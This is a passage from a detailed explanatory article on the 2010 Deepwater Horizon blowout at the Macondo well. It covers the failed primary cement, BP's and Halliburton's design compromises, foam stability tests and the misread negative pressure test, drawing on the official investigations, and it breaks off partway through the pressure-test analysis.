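# Deepwater Horizon and the Correlated Failure of Well-Control Barriers

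## What happened at Macondo, and what was meant to stop it?

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating drilling rig that exploded and burned in the Gulf of Mexico on the evening of 20 April 2010. Its crew had finished drilling an oil well, Macondo, about 50 miles off Louisiana, and was preparing to leave when oil and gas rose through the well and caught fire on the rig. Eleven men died. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days, in the largest offshore spill in United States history.

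Drillers call an uncontrolled release of this kind a blowout, and they rely on more than one barrier to prevent it. A barrier is any equipment, procedure or human action meant to stop oil and gas escaping from a well. Macondo had several barriers, and all of them had failed by the end of that night.

### Keeping a well between two pressures

Oil and gas collect in the pores of deep rock, where the weight of everything above puts them under what engineers call pore pressure. When a drill bit opens the rock, fluid flows into the hole unless something inside the hole presses back at least as hard. An unplanned inflow is a kick, and a kick that nobody brings under control in time becomes a blowout. Macondo had kicks in October 2009 and March 2010, before its last one. Both times the crew closed the well and regained control, though the second kick left drill pipe stuck in the hole and the rig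 had to drill around it.

What presses back during drilling is mud, a dense blend of fluids and weighting agents. The crew pumps it down the drill pipe and out through the bit, and it returns to the rig up the space around the pipe. For the last 5,000 feet at Macondo, from the seabed to the surface, it travelled through the riser, a wide pipe connecting the well to the rig. The denser the mud and the taller the column, the greater the pressure at the bottom. In the industry's units:

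pressure (psi) = 0.052 × mud density (pounds per gallon) × depth (feet)

Macondo's oil lay about 18,100 feet below the rig, and the final mud weighed about 14.17 pounds per gallon, so the mud exerted some 13,300 psi at that depth. The oil's pressure was about 11,850 psi, according to BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010), so the oil stayed in the rock while the mud was in the hole.

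The mud cannot be too heavy, because if its pressure exceeds the fracture pressure, the rock cracks and mud drains into it instead of returning to the rig. The mud column then drops, and the lower pressure can let in a kick. The mud's pressure therefore has to stay above the pore pressure of every exposed layer and below the fracture pressure of the weakest one.

At Macondo these limits were only 0.2 pounds per gallon apart, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012). A layer of salt water near the bottom needed mud of at least 14.1 pounds per gallon to hold it back, while weaker rock cracked at about 14.3. At that depth the gap comes to roughly 190 psi, less than 2 percent of the total pressure. Drillers customarily keep their mud at least 0.5 pounds per gallon below the fracture limit, according to the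 U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014). Mud also exerts more pressure when it is being pumped. BP's engineers calculated that continuing to drill with mud of 14.0 pounds per gallon would put as much pressure on the rock as still mud of nearly 14.5.

When the mud comes close to cracking weak rock, the crew lowers casing, steel pipe that lines the hole, and pumps cement into the gap between the steel and the rock. The crew can then use heavier mud. But each string of casing has to pass through the one before it, so the well narrows every time. Macondo took nine strings instead of the planned eight, and at 18,360 feet there was no room for another string of practical width. BP stopped there, more than a thousand feet short of its target.

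The last string, the production casing, ran down to the oil. The primary cement, around its foot, had to seal the oil off from both the inside of the pipe and the gap around it. The crew can't watch this cement set, so they infer where it has gone from pump pressures and the volume of mud that comes back. The Chemical Safety Board cites a 2007 study by the offshore regulator in which cementing was the most common contributing factor in blowouts between 1992 and 2006.

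Bringing Macondo into production would not take a rig as large as the one needed to drill it, so the Deepwater Horizon was going to secure the well and leave, and another rig would start production later. This routine procedure is called temporary abandonment. The rig takes the riser and the mud inside it when it leaves, so cement or mechanical plugs have to hold back the oil in the mud's place. BP planned to replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet, about 3,300 feet below the seabed, and then set a second cement plug there. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up in May 2010, estimated in *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* that this exchange would reduce the pressure at the bottom of the well by about 2,350 psi. The fluid in the well would then exert roughly 11,000 psi against oil at 11,850 psi. The well would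 be "underbalanced", and the primary cement would have to withstand the difference.

### The companies and the regulator

BP was the operator, the company in charge of the well, and held 65 percent of the lease. Its partners were Anadarko Petroleum and MOEX Offshore. BP engineers in Houston designed the well and specified how to drill it. Two BP well site leaders, known as "company men", directed the work on the rig.

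Transocean owned the rig, employed most of the people on it and maintained its well control equipment. Halliburton supplied and pumped the cement, and its subsidiary Sperry provided the mudloggers, technicians who monitor readings from the well. On 20 April, 126 people from 13 companies were aboard. The Chemical Safety Board counted 18 of them who were closely involved in drilling and abandoning the well or directly oversaw that work.

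The regulator was the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and policed their safety. It approved the permit to drill in May 2009, then a series of changes as the well departed from the plan. On 16 April 2010 it approved a procedure for temporary abandonment, but a BP engineer sent out a different version on the morning of 20 April.

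### The barriers

The National Commission named three things that could have contained the pressure: the cement at the bottom of the well, the mud in the well and riser, and the blowout preventer. The blowout preventer was a 400-ton stack of valves, built by Cameron, which the crew had latched onto the wellhead on the seabed. Rubber rings and steel rams inside it could close around the drill pipe, and another part, the blind shear ram, could cut the pipe and seal the well. The crew could trigger the blind shear ram from the rig, and a remotely operated vehicle could trigger it on the seabed. If the rig lost power, communication and hydraulic pressure, the deadman system was meant to close it automatically.

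Other barriers were checks made by people. Before removing the mud for good, the crew had to find out whether the cement would hold without it. A negative pressure test does this by lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaks in. It was the only test at Macondo that checked the cement at the bottom of the well.

After the test, the driller, two assistant drillers and the mudlogger had to watch for kicks, chiefly by comparing the volume of fluid going into the well with the volume coming out. They had to detect a kick quickly because gas expands as it rises, and closing the blowout preventer does not stop gas that has already passed it. The Commission estimated that a barrel of gas at the seabed could expand more than a hundredfold on its way up the riser.

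BP's plan for 20 April was to remove the mud from the riser before setting the second plug, and the blowout preventer had to stay open while the mud came out. During that time, as the Commission pointed out, the primary cement was the only physical barrier between the oil and the rig. If the cement leaked, someone had to notice, either during the test or afterwards, and close the blowout preventer in time.

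### From the lost mud to the capping

The trouble began when mud cracked the rock near the bottom of the well. The National Commission dated this to 9 April. BP's investigators and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase One Trial* (2014), dated it to 4 April. The earlier date is better supported, because BP's daily drilling reports show the crew already dealing with mud losses on 5 and 6 April.

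- 4 April: at 18,260 feet the mud stops returning to the rig. The crew plugs the cracks with thick fluid, lightens the mud and regains full circulation by 7 April.
- 9 April: the well reaches its final depth of 18,360 feet.
- 19 April, 1:30 p.m.: the crew finishes lowering the production casing, a job of 37 hours.
- 20 April, about 12:40 a.m.: Halliburton's cementers and the rig crew finish pumping the primary cement.
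- 5:00 to 8:00 p.m.: the crew runs the negative pressure test. Pressure in the drill pipe keeps building up again after the crew releases it, but the crew and BP's well site leaders accept the test as a pass.
- 8:02 p.m.: the crew goes back to replacing mud with seawater.
- About 8:52 p.m.: the well becomes underbalanced and starts to flow, according to a computer model that BP's investigators commissioned.
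- 9:01 p.m.: pressure in the drill pipe, which had been falling, begins to climb. Nobody closes the well.
- Between 9:40 and 9:43 p.m.: mud spews onto the rig floor. The crew closes parts of the blowout preventer and routes the flow into a separator that cannot handle so much of it, and gas spreads over the rig.
- About 9:49 p.m.: the first explosion.
- 22 April: the rig capsizes and sinks after burning for some 36 hours, and the riser breaks.
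- 15 July: engineers cap the well, 87 days into the spill. In mid-September they seal it permanently with cement through a relief well.

After the explosions the blowout preventer failed to seal the well, for reasons that investigators still dispute.

### The dead, the injured and the oil

Eleven men died: Jason Anderson, Dale Burkeen, Donald Clark, Stephen Curtis, Gordon Jones, Wyatt Kemp, Karl Kleppinger, Keith Blair Manuel, Dewey Revette, Shane Roshto and Adam Weise. Revette was the driller on duty, Clark and Curtis were his assistants, and Anderson was a toolpusher, a supervisor of the drill crew. BP and the Chemical Safety Board counted 17 injured, most or all of them seriously. The court counted "at least seventeen", and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Deepwater Horizon* page lists 16.

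The size of the spill is less certain, because no meter measured the flow. The government estimated that 5.0 million barrels of oil left the reservoir, and BP estimated 3.26 million. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana settled on 4.0 million in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase Two Trial* (2015). Response crews captured 810,000 barrels before the oil reached the sea, so the court's figure for oil that entered the Gulf is 3.19 million barrels. The comparable government figure is 4.19 million, not the 5 million that people usually quote.

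Much of the argument was about how much the reservoir rock compresses as the pressure in it falls, since more compressible rock gives up more oil for the same drop in pressure. BP relied on laboratory tests of rock samples from the well. The government's lawyers replied that 21 of the 44 samples had been too fragile to test, which biased the results towards strong rock, and that the laboratory had measured compressibility on only three. Judge Carl Barbier thought each side had exposed real faults in the other's evidence. He gave no calculation for his figure of 4.0 million barrels, which was a judgment between two sets of experts, made to set the maximum penalty.

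### The investigations

The inquiries differ in what their authors could see and in what they were for.

- BP's internal team reported first, on 8 September 2010. It had part of the rig's real-time data and more than 50 specialists, but little physical evidence and restricted access to witnesses.
- The National Commission published its final report on 11 January 2011. The Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) followed in February with the detail. Its investigators had voluntary interviews, BP's supporting documents and laboratory tests that Chevron ran on Halliburton's cement materials. When the Commission reported, the forensic examination of the blowout preventer was still under way.
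- The Coast Guard and the offshore regulator investigated jointly and heard witnesses in public from May 2010. The Coast Guard took the fire, the evacuation and the sinking. The regulator, by then renamed BOEMRE, took the well and the blowout preventer, and published BOEMRE's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) on 14 September. It was examining a well that it had itself approved under its old name.
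- The National Academies' committee published in 2012, with the earlier reports to draw on.
- The Chemical Safety Board issued the first of its four volumes on 5 June 2014. The second contains its own technical analysis of the blowout preventer.
- The federal court heard 29 days of evidence on the blowout in 2013, without a jury, and ruled on 4 September 2014. Its ruling on the size of the spill came on 15 January 2015. The companies could attack each other's experts in court, which no earlier inquiry had offered to the same degree. But the judge's task was to assign legal fault, and he gave 67 percent to BP, 30 to Transocean and 3 to Halliburton.

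Transocean produced its own report as well, and so did the Marshall Islands, whose flag the rig flew, and a study group at Berkeley.

Investigators cannot recover some of the evidence. The failed cement lies more than two miles beneath the seabed. The full record of the drilling data sank with the rig, leaving only the smaller set that Sperry's system had sent ashore. Several of the men who interpreted the pressure test and watched the well that evening died in the explosions, so nobody can ask them what they saw on their screens or why they carried on.

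## Why did the cement fail to seal the well?

The primary cement had to fill the gap around the bottom of the casing and the last 180 feet inside it, known as the shoe track. The cement in the shoe track was meant to stop any oil that got past the cement around the casing from rising up the pipe. Investigators agree that the cement failed, but they have had to infer why from the risks that BP and Halliburton took with it, and they disagree about which of those risks mattered.

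### Sparing the rock

Many of the risks stemmed from the mud losses of early April. Over the life of the well, the crew had lost about 16,000 barrels of mud into the rock, which cost BP more than $13 million. If the rock cracked again during the cement job, cement could drain into the cracks and leave the gap around the casing open to oil. John Guide, who led BP's wells team from Houston, said after the accident that this "was the No. 1 risk".

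BP's plan of 15 April aimed to keep the pressure of the moving fluid below that of still mud weighing 14.5 pounds per gallon. This limit was slightly above 14.3, the National Academies' figure for the point at which the rock would crack. To stay under the limit, BP accepted a series of compromises, which the National Commission and its chief counsel detailed.

| BP's choice | The alternative | How it spared the rock | What it put at risk |
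|---|---|---|---|
| Circulate about 350 barrels of mud before cementing | 2,760 barrels, enough to bring mud from the bottom up to the rig | Less time with the pumps pressing on the rock | Old mud and debris stay in the gap, and nobody can check the bottom mud for gas |
| Pump the cement at 4 barrels a minute or less | A faster rate, as in earlier plans | Lower pumping pressure | Cement flows past the mud instead of scouring it away |
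| Use about 60 barrels of cement | A larger volume, the industry's usual insurance | A shorter column of cement | A little mud, or a small error in placement, does more harm |
| Put the top of the cement about 500 feet above the highest oil or gas | 1,000 feet, under BP's own guideline | A shorter column of cement | Less cement between the oil and the open gap |
| Lighten the cement with nitrogen foam | Plain cement at 16.7 pounds per gallon | A weight of 14.5 pounds per gallon | The gas can escape or leave the cement porous |

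BP had reasons for each of these decisions. The crew had circulated a full well's worth of mud on 16 April, before the casing went in, and recorded no losses. Repeating this once the casing was in could have taken 12 hours, and operators in deep water often skip it. The 500 feet of cement satisfied the federal rule, but BP's guideline called for 1,000 feet unless the team proved the height of the cement with an acoustic log, in which case 100 feet was enough. So 500 feet met the guideline only if BP ran a log, which it later decided not to do.

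The compromises also interfered with one another. Pumping slowly meant the cement would take longer to reach the bottom, so it needed more retarder, a chemical that delays setting but can make foam less stable. Brian Morel, a BP drilling engineer, wrote to Halliburton on 17 April that he would take the extra pumping time "with the added risk of having issues with the nitrogen".

The chief counsel found no sign that anyone at BP had listed all the risks of the cement job or asked how likely it was to succeed given all of them. A representative of another major oil company told the chief counsel's team that, with so many risks, their company would not have counted the cement as a barrier in the gap around the casing, even after a successful negative pressure test.

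The fragile rock only partly explains the cement design. Morel had suggested foam before the April losses because it might make the cement last longer. BP probably also had a second reason to keep the cement column short, and that reason affected its choice of casing too.

### The long string and the liner

BP could finish the well with either of two kinds of casing. A long string is a continuous pipe from the seabed to the bottom of the well. A liner is a shorter pipe that hangs from the casing above it, and another rig can later extend it to the seabed. BP had planned to use a long string from the start, and operators in the Gulf routinely use long strings.

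A liner would have been easier to cement at Macondo than the long string. In a long string, the cement travels through more casing and picks up more of the mud that clings to the wall. Rubber wiper plugs travel with the cement to clean the wall and keep the fluids apart, but Macondo's casing narrowed from 9⅞ inches to 7 inches, which made this harder. The crew could have rotated a liner to help the cement push out the mud. A liner also has a mechanical seal at its top, so engineers can pump more cement, accept some losses and repair the job afterwards.

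BP's case for the long string was mostly about the years after drilling. Hot oil from a producing well heats the fluid behind the casing, and that fluid can crush the pipe if it has no room to expand. The long string, with a short column of cement around it, left the fluid a way out into the rock. It also needed one fewer seal and would save $7 million to $10 million when BP completed the well. However, a BP casing specialist who checked the liner for the pressure problem at short notice found nothing wrong.

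The choice between a long string and a liner came to depend on Halliburton's computer model of the cement job. On 9 April BP's team rejected one run because it gave a lower pressure at the bottom of the well than the mud alone would exert. A BP manager thought the pressure in the next run was too high. These early results suggested that the engineers could not reliably cement a long string, so they switched to a liner, which others at BP resisted. Erick Cunningham, BP's in-house cementing expert, then reviewed the inputs and found that they did not match the latest measurements from the well. With corrected inputs, the model showed that a long string could work, and by the end of the meeting on 14 April the engineers had returned to that plan.

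Correcting the inputs was reasonable, but the new run still assumed a hole of ideal shape because BP did not yet have measurements of its width. It also assumed that the casing would sit close to the centre of the hole, and nobody checked whether the rig had the equipment to keep it there. The chief counsel thought the engineers should have asked which design suited the well instead of looking for a way to make the long string work.

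### Six centralizers or twenty-one

Centralizers hold the casing away from the wall of the hole. If the casing leans to one side, cement rises through the wide part of the gap and leaves mud in the narrow part. Engineers call this channelling, because the leftover mud forms a channel that can later let oil or gas past the cement.

BP's September 2009 plan called for at least 16 centralizers and its January 2010 plan for at least 11, both for a deeper well. On 31 March Morel asked the supplier, Weatherford, for seven to ten. Weatherford had six in stock and needed up to ten days to make more. BP had time to order more but settled for six.

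On 15 April BP gave Jesse Gagliano, Halliburton's cementing engineer, the real measurements of the hole. Gagliano ran the model again and found that six centralizers would leave channels. Ten would leave less channelling, but still a good deal, and 21 would reduce it further. Guide was out of the office, so Gregg Walz, who led BP's drilling engineers, got approval from Guide's superior to fly out 15 more, as many as one helicopter could carry. The engineers were still worried about the rock, because channelling would force the cement higher up the wide side of the gap and the taller column would press harder on the bottom. They seem to have thought much less about whether oil could get through the channels.

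The 15 centralizers reached the rig the next morning. The team had not expected a design that slid onto the casing and needed separate collars to hold it in place. Weatherford had sent drawings showing this design the day before. Guide objected that it would add 45 pieces that could come off on the way down, and that fitting them would take ten hours. BP had had trouble with the design before, and casing that jams halfway down a well is a serious problem. Walz agreed to go back to six centralizers.

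The collars were on a boat due that afternoon, in time for the job. A Weatherford technician had flown out with the centralizers, but BP's team did not ask for his opinion or ask Halliburton to model the job with six centralizers. One engineer wrote to Morel, "who cares, it's done, end of story". The engineers assumed the worst outcome was a "squeeze", a repair in which the crew punches holes in the casing and forces fresh cement through them.

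Gagliano learned of the decision from a Halliburton colleague, asked BP to confirm it and got no answer. He ran the model again and sent BP the result at 9 p.m. on 18 April, more than 17 hours after the crew began lowering the casing. The model predicted channelling and a "SEVERE" potential for gas flow. Gagliano did not flag the danger in his emails, and he later told congressional investigators that he had not expected a well control problem.

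Halliburton has since argued that the missing centralizers caused the cement to fail, while BP has argued that they probably made no difference at the main reservoir. The chief counsel accepted neither claim. Gagliano's last run assumed seven evenly spaced centralizers, but BP had used six and placed them where Morel thought they would do most good. The run also used the wrong reservoir pressure. Ten months after the blowout, Halliburton had not produced a corrected run, and the chief counsel inferred that the result did not help the company. BP, for its part, had believed the model enough to fly more centralizers to the rig by helicopter. Channelling could have mattered even though the oil came up inside the pipe, because the oil would never have reached the shoe track if the cement around the casing had been sound. Using only six centralizers was therefore a real risk, but there is no proof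 that channels formed.

### Four tests of the foam

Foamed cement is cement slurry with fine bubbles of nitrogen in it. The bubbles have to stay small, separate and evenly spread until the cement sets. If they merge, the hardened cement can be porous enough for oil and gas to pass through, and in a bad case the nitrogen breaks out of the slurry altogether. One of BP's cementing experts warned Morel on 8 March that the oil-based mud in the well would destabilize the foam if the two mixed. Halliburton therefore pumped a little plain cement ahead of the foam.

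To test foamed cement, a laboratory whips the slurry to the planned density, which at Macondo was 14.5 pounds per gallon, lets it harden in a cylinder, and weighs the top and bottom of the sample. Both should be close to the planned density. A heavier sample means that gas has escaped or that the technicians never mixed in enough. Halliburton's laboratory ran the test four times, and the chief counsel later pieced the results together from the company's internal records.

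| Approximate date | Density at top and bottom (pounds per gallon) | Time spent stirring the heated slurry first | Result | When BP received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 16.8 and 17.6 | None | Unstable | Not before the job |
| 17 February | 15.9 and 15.9 | 2 hours | Unstable | 8 March |
| 13 April | 15.7 and 15.1 | 1.5 hours | Unstable | Never |
| 18 April | 15.0 and 15.0 | 3 hours | Arguable | 26 April, after the blowout |

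The first sample was heavier than the plain slurry, so it can have held little or no gas. BP received the second result in a technical report attached to an email about another string of casing. The report had no pass mark or summary, and there is no evidence that anyone at BP looked at the foam figures. BP's engineers already thought that Gagliano left tests too late and had asked Halliburton to replace him, but they did not check his work more closely in the meantime. When the chief counsel's team asked why BP had not insisted on seeing the results before the job, a BP representative answered, "I think we didn't appreciate the importance of the foam stability tests."

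Halliburton relies on the fourth test. The sample was even throughout and only half a pound over the target, and the industry has not defined how large a difference counts as failure. But the laboratory had stirred the slurry for three hours at 180 degrees Fahrenheit. Several experts told the chief counsel's team that this makes a pass more likely, and that a rig crew normally foams the slurry without circulating it first. It is also unclear whether anyone saw the result in time. Halliburton first said that the test took 48 hours, which would mean it ended after the cement was in the well. Months later it produced a computer record showing that the test had finished on the afternoon of 19 April, a few hours before pumping began. It offered no evidence that any engineer had read the result by then.

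Halliburton discounts the other three tests. It contends that the laboratory ran the first April test wrongly and that the February recipe was different, with about twice as much retarder. Even so, on 15 April, days before the job, every result the company had was a failure, and that was reason enough to change the recipe. Richard Vargo, a Halliburton cementing expert, told the Commission that he would not choose to run the slurry.

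Halliburton had made the dry cement for Kodiak, another BP well, and it was still on board the rig. The federal court found that nobody had meant to foam it at Kodiak, and that BP "pressed forward without a successful foam stability test", according to extracts in Morrow & Sheppard's *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part II*, a law firm's account of the case. When Cunningham looked at the recipe after the blowout, he was surprised that it included a defoamer.

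Later tests also indicated that the slurry was unstable. Chevron's laboratory ran nine tests for the Commission using the same kinds of ingredients, and none produced a stable foam. BP's investigators, relying largely on tests of a substitute slurry, concluded that nitrogen had probably broken out of the cement around the casing.

The National Academies were more cautious because the laboratories had tested the foam at atmospheric pressure. The Academies calculated that gas made up 66 percent of the foam's volume at the surface but only 17 percent at the bottom of the well, where the pressure was more than 13,000 psi. Foam that collapsed in the laboratory might therefore have remained stable in the well. The tests are good evidence that Halliburton should not have pumped this cement, but weaker evidence of what happened to it at 18,000 feet.

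### The valves that may have stayed open

The float collar, a fitting with two flap valves, sat at the top of the shoe track. While the crew lowered the casing, a small tube held the flaps open so that mud could flow in. Before cementing, the crew had to "convert" the valves by pumping mud fast enough to push the tube out. The flaps would then spring shut and let fluid pass only downwards, so that the cement could not flow back up the pipe. Conversion required a flow of about 6 barrels a minute by Weatherford's specifications, or at least 5 according to the National Academies.

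BP's earlier plan would have pumped 8 barrels a minute through the valves. After the mud losses, the engineers cut the rate to protect the rock, and nobody seems to have noticed that the new rate was below the one specified for converting the valves. The plan of 15 April called for both at least 8 barrels a minute to convert them and 3 barrels a minute to keep the pressure down. Weatherford could easily have supplied a collar that converted at a lower rate.

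On the afternoon of 19 April the crew could not get mud to flow. They raised the pressure nine times, and at 3,142 psi something gave way and the mud began to move. The steady flow never exceeded 4.3 barrels a minute. BP's team took the drop in pressure to mean the valves had converted, but it could equally have come from debris clearing from the end of the casing. Weatherford had also told Morel that at 1,300 psi the ball inside the tube could come out and leave the valves open. Morel wrote to Weatherford that day that he was "still not sure what we blew yet".

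The pump pressure also looked wrong. Pumping mud at 4 barrels a minute took only 340 psi, when the mud contractor's model had predicted 570. The men on the rig switched pumps and got nearly 400, then decided the gauge was probably broken. BP has since said the prediction was wrong and the reading was normal. At the time, though, the men trusted the prediction, and there is no evidence that they tested the gauge.

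After the cement job, two men checked the valves by releasing the pressure and watching how much fluid came back. They saw about 5.5 barrels, close to the 5 that the models predicted, and then a trickle that stopped. The National Academies calculated that closed valves should have returned only 3.4 barrels and concluded that the valves were probably open. The chief counsel thought the check could not show whether they had closed, because the cement outside exerted only about 38 psi more pressure than the mud inside, too little to produce an obvious flow. Tests commissioned by BP suggest that a brief surge when the blockage cleared might, by chance, have converted the valves so that they closed.

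Open valves in the float collar would have let cement flow back into the casing, bringing mud or foam with it. Closed valves might still not have held back the oil. BP's investigators counted the float collar as a barrier, but Weatherford sells it only to stop cement from flowing back.

### Why full returns looked like success

Throughout the cement job, the volume of mud coming out of the well matched the volume the crew pumped in, which drillers call full returns. The crew also saw the top plug land on schedule and the pressure rise slightly, a sign that cement might be moving up the gap outside the casing. At 5:45 a.m. on 20 April, one of Halliburton's men on the rig emailed that the job "went well", and Morel praised the cement team.

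Full returns proved that the rock had not cracked, but cement can leave channels, mix with mud or lose its gas even when every barrel of mud comes back. BP's technical guidance did not list full returns as evidence of a seal. The rise in pressure was about 100 psi, which one expert called "nearly unreadable". The bottom plug had also landed 9 barrels early, which may mean that it had bypassed mud on the way down.

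BP designed the cement job to avoid losing fluid into the surrounding rock, then judged the job by whether fluid had been lost. Pumping less cement, and pumping it more slowly, made full returns (as much fluid coming back up the well as was pumped in) more likely but reduced the chance of a good seal. The more effectively these precautions prevented losses, the weaker full returns were as evidence that the cement had sealed the well.

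A cement evaluation log would have tested the cement more directly. Technicians lower a tool that sends sound into the casing, and the echo changes with the amount and quality of the cement behind it. BP had a crew from Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, waiting on the rig to do this for about $128,000. But under the decision tree the engineers had drawn up on 15 April, the first step was to check whether there had been losses during the job. BP found none, so it sent the crew home after the 7:30 a.m. meeting on 20 April. They left by helicopter at about 11:15. Skipping the log probably saved BP about eight hours of rig time. Gagliano had been present when BP discussed the criteria, but he never said that full returns could not rule out channelling.

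A cement evaluation log would not necessarily have prevented the blowout. It cannot examine cement in the shoe track or below the float collar, and the collar sat above the bottom of the deepest reservoir. It also works best once the cement is fully hard, which can take more than 48 hours. Most operators would have waited to run it until they completed the well. The chief counsel still thought BP should have run the log, because this cement job was unusually risky and BP was about to rely on the cement alone. A log might have shown channels higher up, and waiting to run one would have given the cement more time to set.

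### How the oil got into the pipe

BP, Transocean, the chief counsel and the National Academies all concluded that the oil came up inside the casing, although many engineers at first thought it had come up the gap outside. The equipment that BP recovered in the autumn of 2010 supported this conclusion. Oil had worn the threads inside the top of the casing almost flat, while the outside looked new and still had a white mark made before installation. Fluid from the gap was about as heavy as the mud that the crew had left there. Halliburton maintained that the oil came up outside, citing a drop in pressure at the end of the cement job, but its own model had predicted some drop.

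The oil's path into the casing is harder to explain. Unstable foam could account for a leak around the casing, but the cement meant for the shoe track was not foamed, and a fairly small amount of good cement there would have blocked the pipe. The National Academies suggested that this cement never got there intact. It weighed 16.7 pounds per gallon, and the crew pumped it in on top of foamed cement that weighed only about 6 near the surface. The heavy cement probably sank into or through the foam and left foam in the shoe track. The Academies estimated that when the negative pressure test began, clean foam would have had a strength of about 1,100 psi, and foam with 5 percent mud about 850 psi. The test put about 1,000 psi across the foam. The strength estimates rely on a rule of thumb for how much foaming weakens cement, since nobody measured the foam's strength directly.

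Mud could have ruined the shoe track cement even without any foam. The chief counsel's team doubted this because Chevron's tests suggested that cement with 25 percent mud would still set well enough. Yet the National Academies, also using Chevron's data, put the strength of that mixture at only 308 psi by the time of the test, compared with 3,261 psi for clean cement. Given those numbers, the team's doubt looks misplaced, although it would still take a lot of mud to ruin the cement.

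The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found instead that the valves never converted and that the attempt to convert them broke open the shoe track. In the court's account, cement flowed out through the break to the wrong place, and oil later came in through the same break. BP asked the court to withdraw this finding and blame defective Halliburton cement. It argued, according to the court's order of 13 November 2014, that the finding rested on expert testimony that the judge should not have admitted. The cause mattered in assigning blame because BP had directed the attempt to convert the valves and Halliburton had supplied the cement.

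The National Academies had called a split in the casing unlikely, partly because the top plug landed after the right volume of fluid had been pumped and then held pressure. That is evidence against a split above the float collar, but the court found that the casing broke below it. The chief counsel also thought a break there unlikely but could not rule it out, and the pressures BP recorded when it killed the well in August were not precise enough to show whether the casing had broken there.

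BP's men on the rig had considered a break. Bob Kaluza, one of the two well site leaders, said on 19 April that he was afraid they had "blown something higher up". He and Morel decided that they could not fix a leak at that stage, and that the later pressure tests would reveal one. The first of those tests raised the pressure inside the casing but could not reach anything below the top plug, so only the negative pressure test could reveal a leak there.

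## Why was a failed pressure test accepted as a pass?

For three hours on the evening of 20 April, gauges on the rig showed that something was leaking into the well. Every party to the dispute now agrees on this, according to the National Commission's chief counsel. The men on the rig discussed the same readings at length and decided that the well was sound.

### What counts as a pass

A negative pressure test puts the well, briefly and under control, in the state it will be in once the rig has gone. The expected drop in pressure at the bottom of Macondo came from replacing 8,367 feet of mud, at about 14.0 pounds per gallon, with seawater at 8.6:

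0.052 × 8,367 × (14.0 − 8.6) ≈ 2,350 psi

To get this effect while the riser is still full of mud, the crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe, which pushes the mud out of the upper part of the well and up past the blowout preventer. They then close an annular preventer, one of the blowout preventer's rubber rings, around the drill pipe. The ring supports the mud in the riser, so the only fluid weighing on the well below is the seawater in the drill pipe and the mud left underneath.

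Closing the ring traps some pressure, so the crew bleeds it off by opening a valve at the top of the drill pipe and letting fluid out until the gauge reads zero. After that, no fluid should come out if the valve is open, and the pressure should stay at zero if it is closed. Any lasting flow or rise in pressure means that fluid is entering the well. Experts for opposing sides at the 2013 trial agreed on this standard, and one of Transocean's experts added that an inconclusive test is a failed one. A crew that suspects a leak can reopen the ring and let the heavy mud press on the well while the engineers work out what to do.

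### The readings

The pressure figures below come from the National Commission. Most of the times of events come from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), which covers the human factors in the accident.

| Approximate time | Line | Pressure after bleeding off | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:00 p.m. | Drill pipe | 266 psi, the lowest the crew could reach | Rose to 1,262 psi |
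| 5:25 p.m. | Drill pipe | 0 psi | Rose to at least 773 psi |
| 5:50 to 6:35 p.m. | Drill pipe | 0 psi | Rose to 1,400 psi |
| 7:10 to 7:55 p.m. | Kill line | 0 psi | No flow for 30 minutes, while the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi |

After the first reading, the crew noticed that the fluid in the riser was dropping and took this to mean that the annular preventer was leaking. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's most senior manager on board, had it closed more tightly. The crew topped up the riser, and it stayed full. Such a leak is common and could explain the first rise in pressure, but not the next two, which came after the crew had fixed it.

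Don Vidrine, BP's night-shift well site leader, was taking over from Bob Kaluza at about this time. He wanted to repeat the test on the kill line, a pipe about three inches wide that runs down the outside of the riser to the blowout preventer. Harrell normally ran the test on the drill pipe, according to testimony published by BSEE, the offshore safety regulator that succeeded BOEMRE. Vidrine seems to have wanted the kill line because BP had named it in its permit application, though the Commission noted that neither version of the test matched the one in the application. At about 7:55 p.m., after half an hour without flow from the kill line, the well site leaders declared the test a success and the drill crew agreed.

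### Two gauges on the same well

The drill pipe and the kill line opened into the same body of fluid beneath the closed ring, the drill pipe at 8,367 feet and the kill line at the seabed. If seawater filled both lines and the well between their openings, the two gauges had to agree. A difference of 1,400 psi meant that something was wrong with one of the lines. The zero reading was more doubtful because a blocked line can read zero whatever the pressure in the well, whereas pressure that returns after a crew has bled it off must have a source.

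BP's investigators suggested that someone had left a valve on the kill line closed. Another possibility, which the Commission thought more remote, is that gas and cold seawater formed an icy plug. The most widely suspected cause is the spacer, a fluid the crew pumped between the mud and the seawater to keep them from mixing.

BP had chosen an unusual spacer. After the mud losses in early April, the rig was carrying two batches of thick fluid made to plug cracks in rock. If they went unused, BP would have to dispose of them on shore as hazardous waste, but the rules allowed it to dump water-based fluids overboard once they had been through a well. BP therefore had the two batches combined to make more than 400 barrels of spacer. Nobody at BP or on the rig had used such a mixture as a spacer before, and nobody had tested it thoroughly for the purpose. Four days before the blowout, an engineer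 at M-I SWACO, the mud contractor, had pointed out that it might plug narrow passages.

The spacer was also heavy, at 16 pounds per gallon, so it could sink through the seawater meant to push it up. The plan was to lift all of it above the blowout preventer before closing the ring, but the crew did not pump enough seawater. M-I SWACO based its procedure on the rig's pumps delivering 96.1 percent of their theoretical output. The Chemical Safety Board put the true figure at about 90 percent, which would leave the planned 805 barrels roughly 50 short.

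The drill pipe pressure gave a clue to this before the test began. When pumping stopped, the heavy fluid in the riser was pushing back against the lighter seawater in the drill pipe. With 3,746 feet of mud and 1,255 feet of spacer above the blowout preventer, the Chemical Safety Board calculated what the gauge should have read:

0.052 × (3,746 × 14.2 + 1,255 × 16 − 5,001 × 8.55) ≈ 1,600 psi

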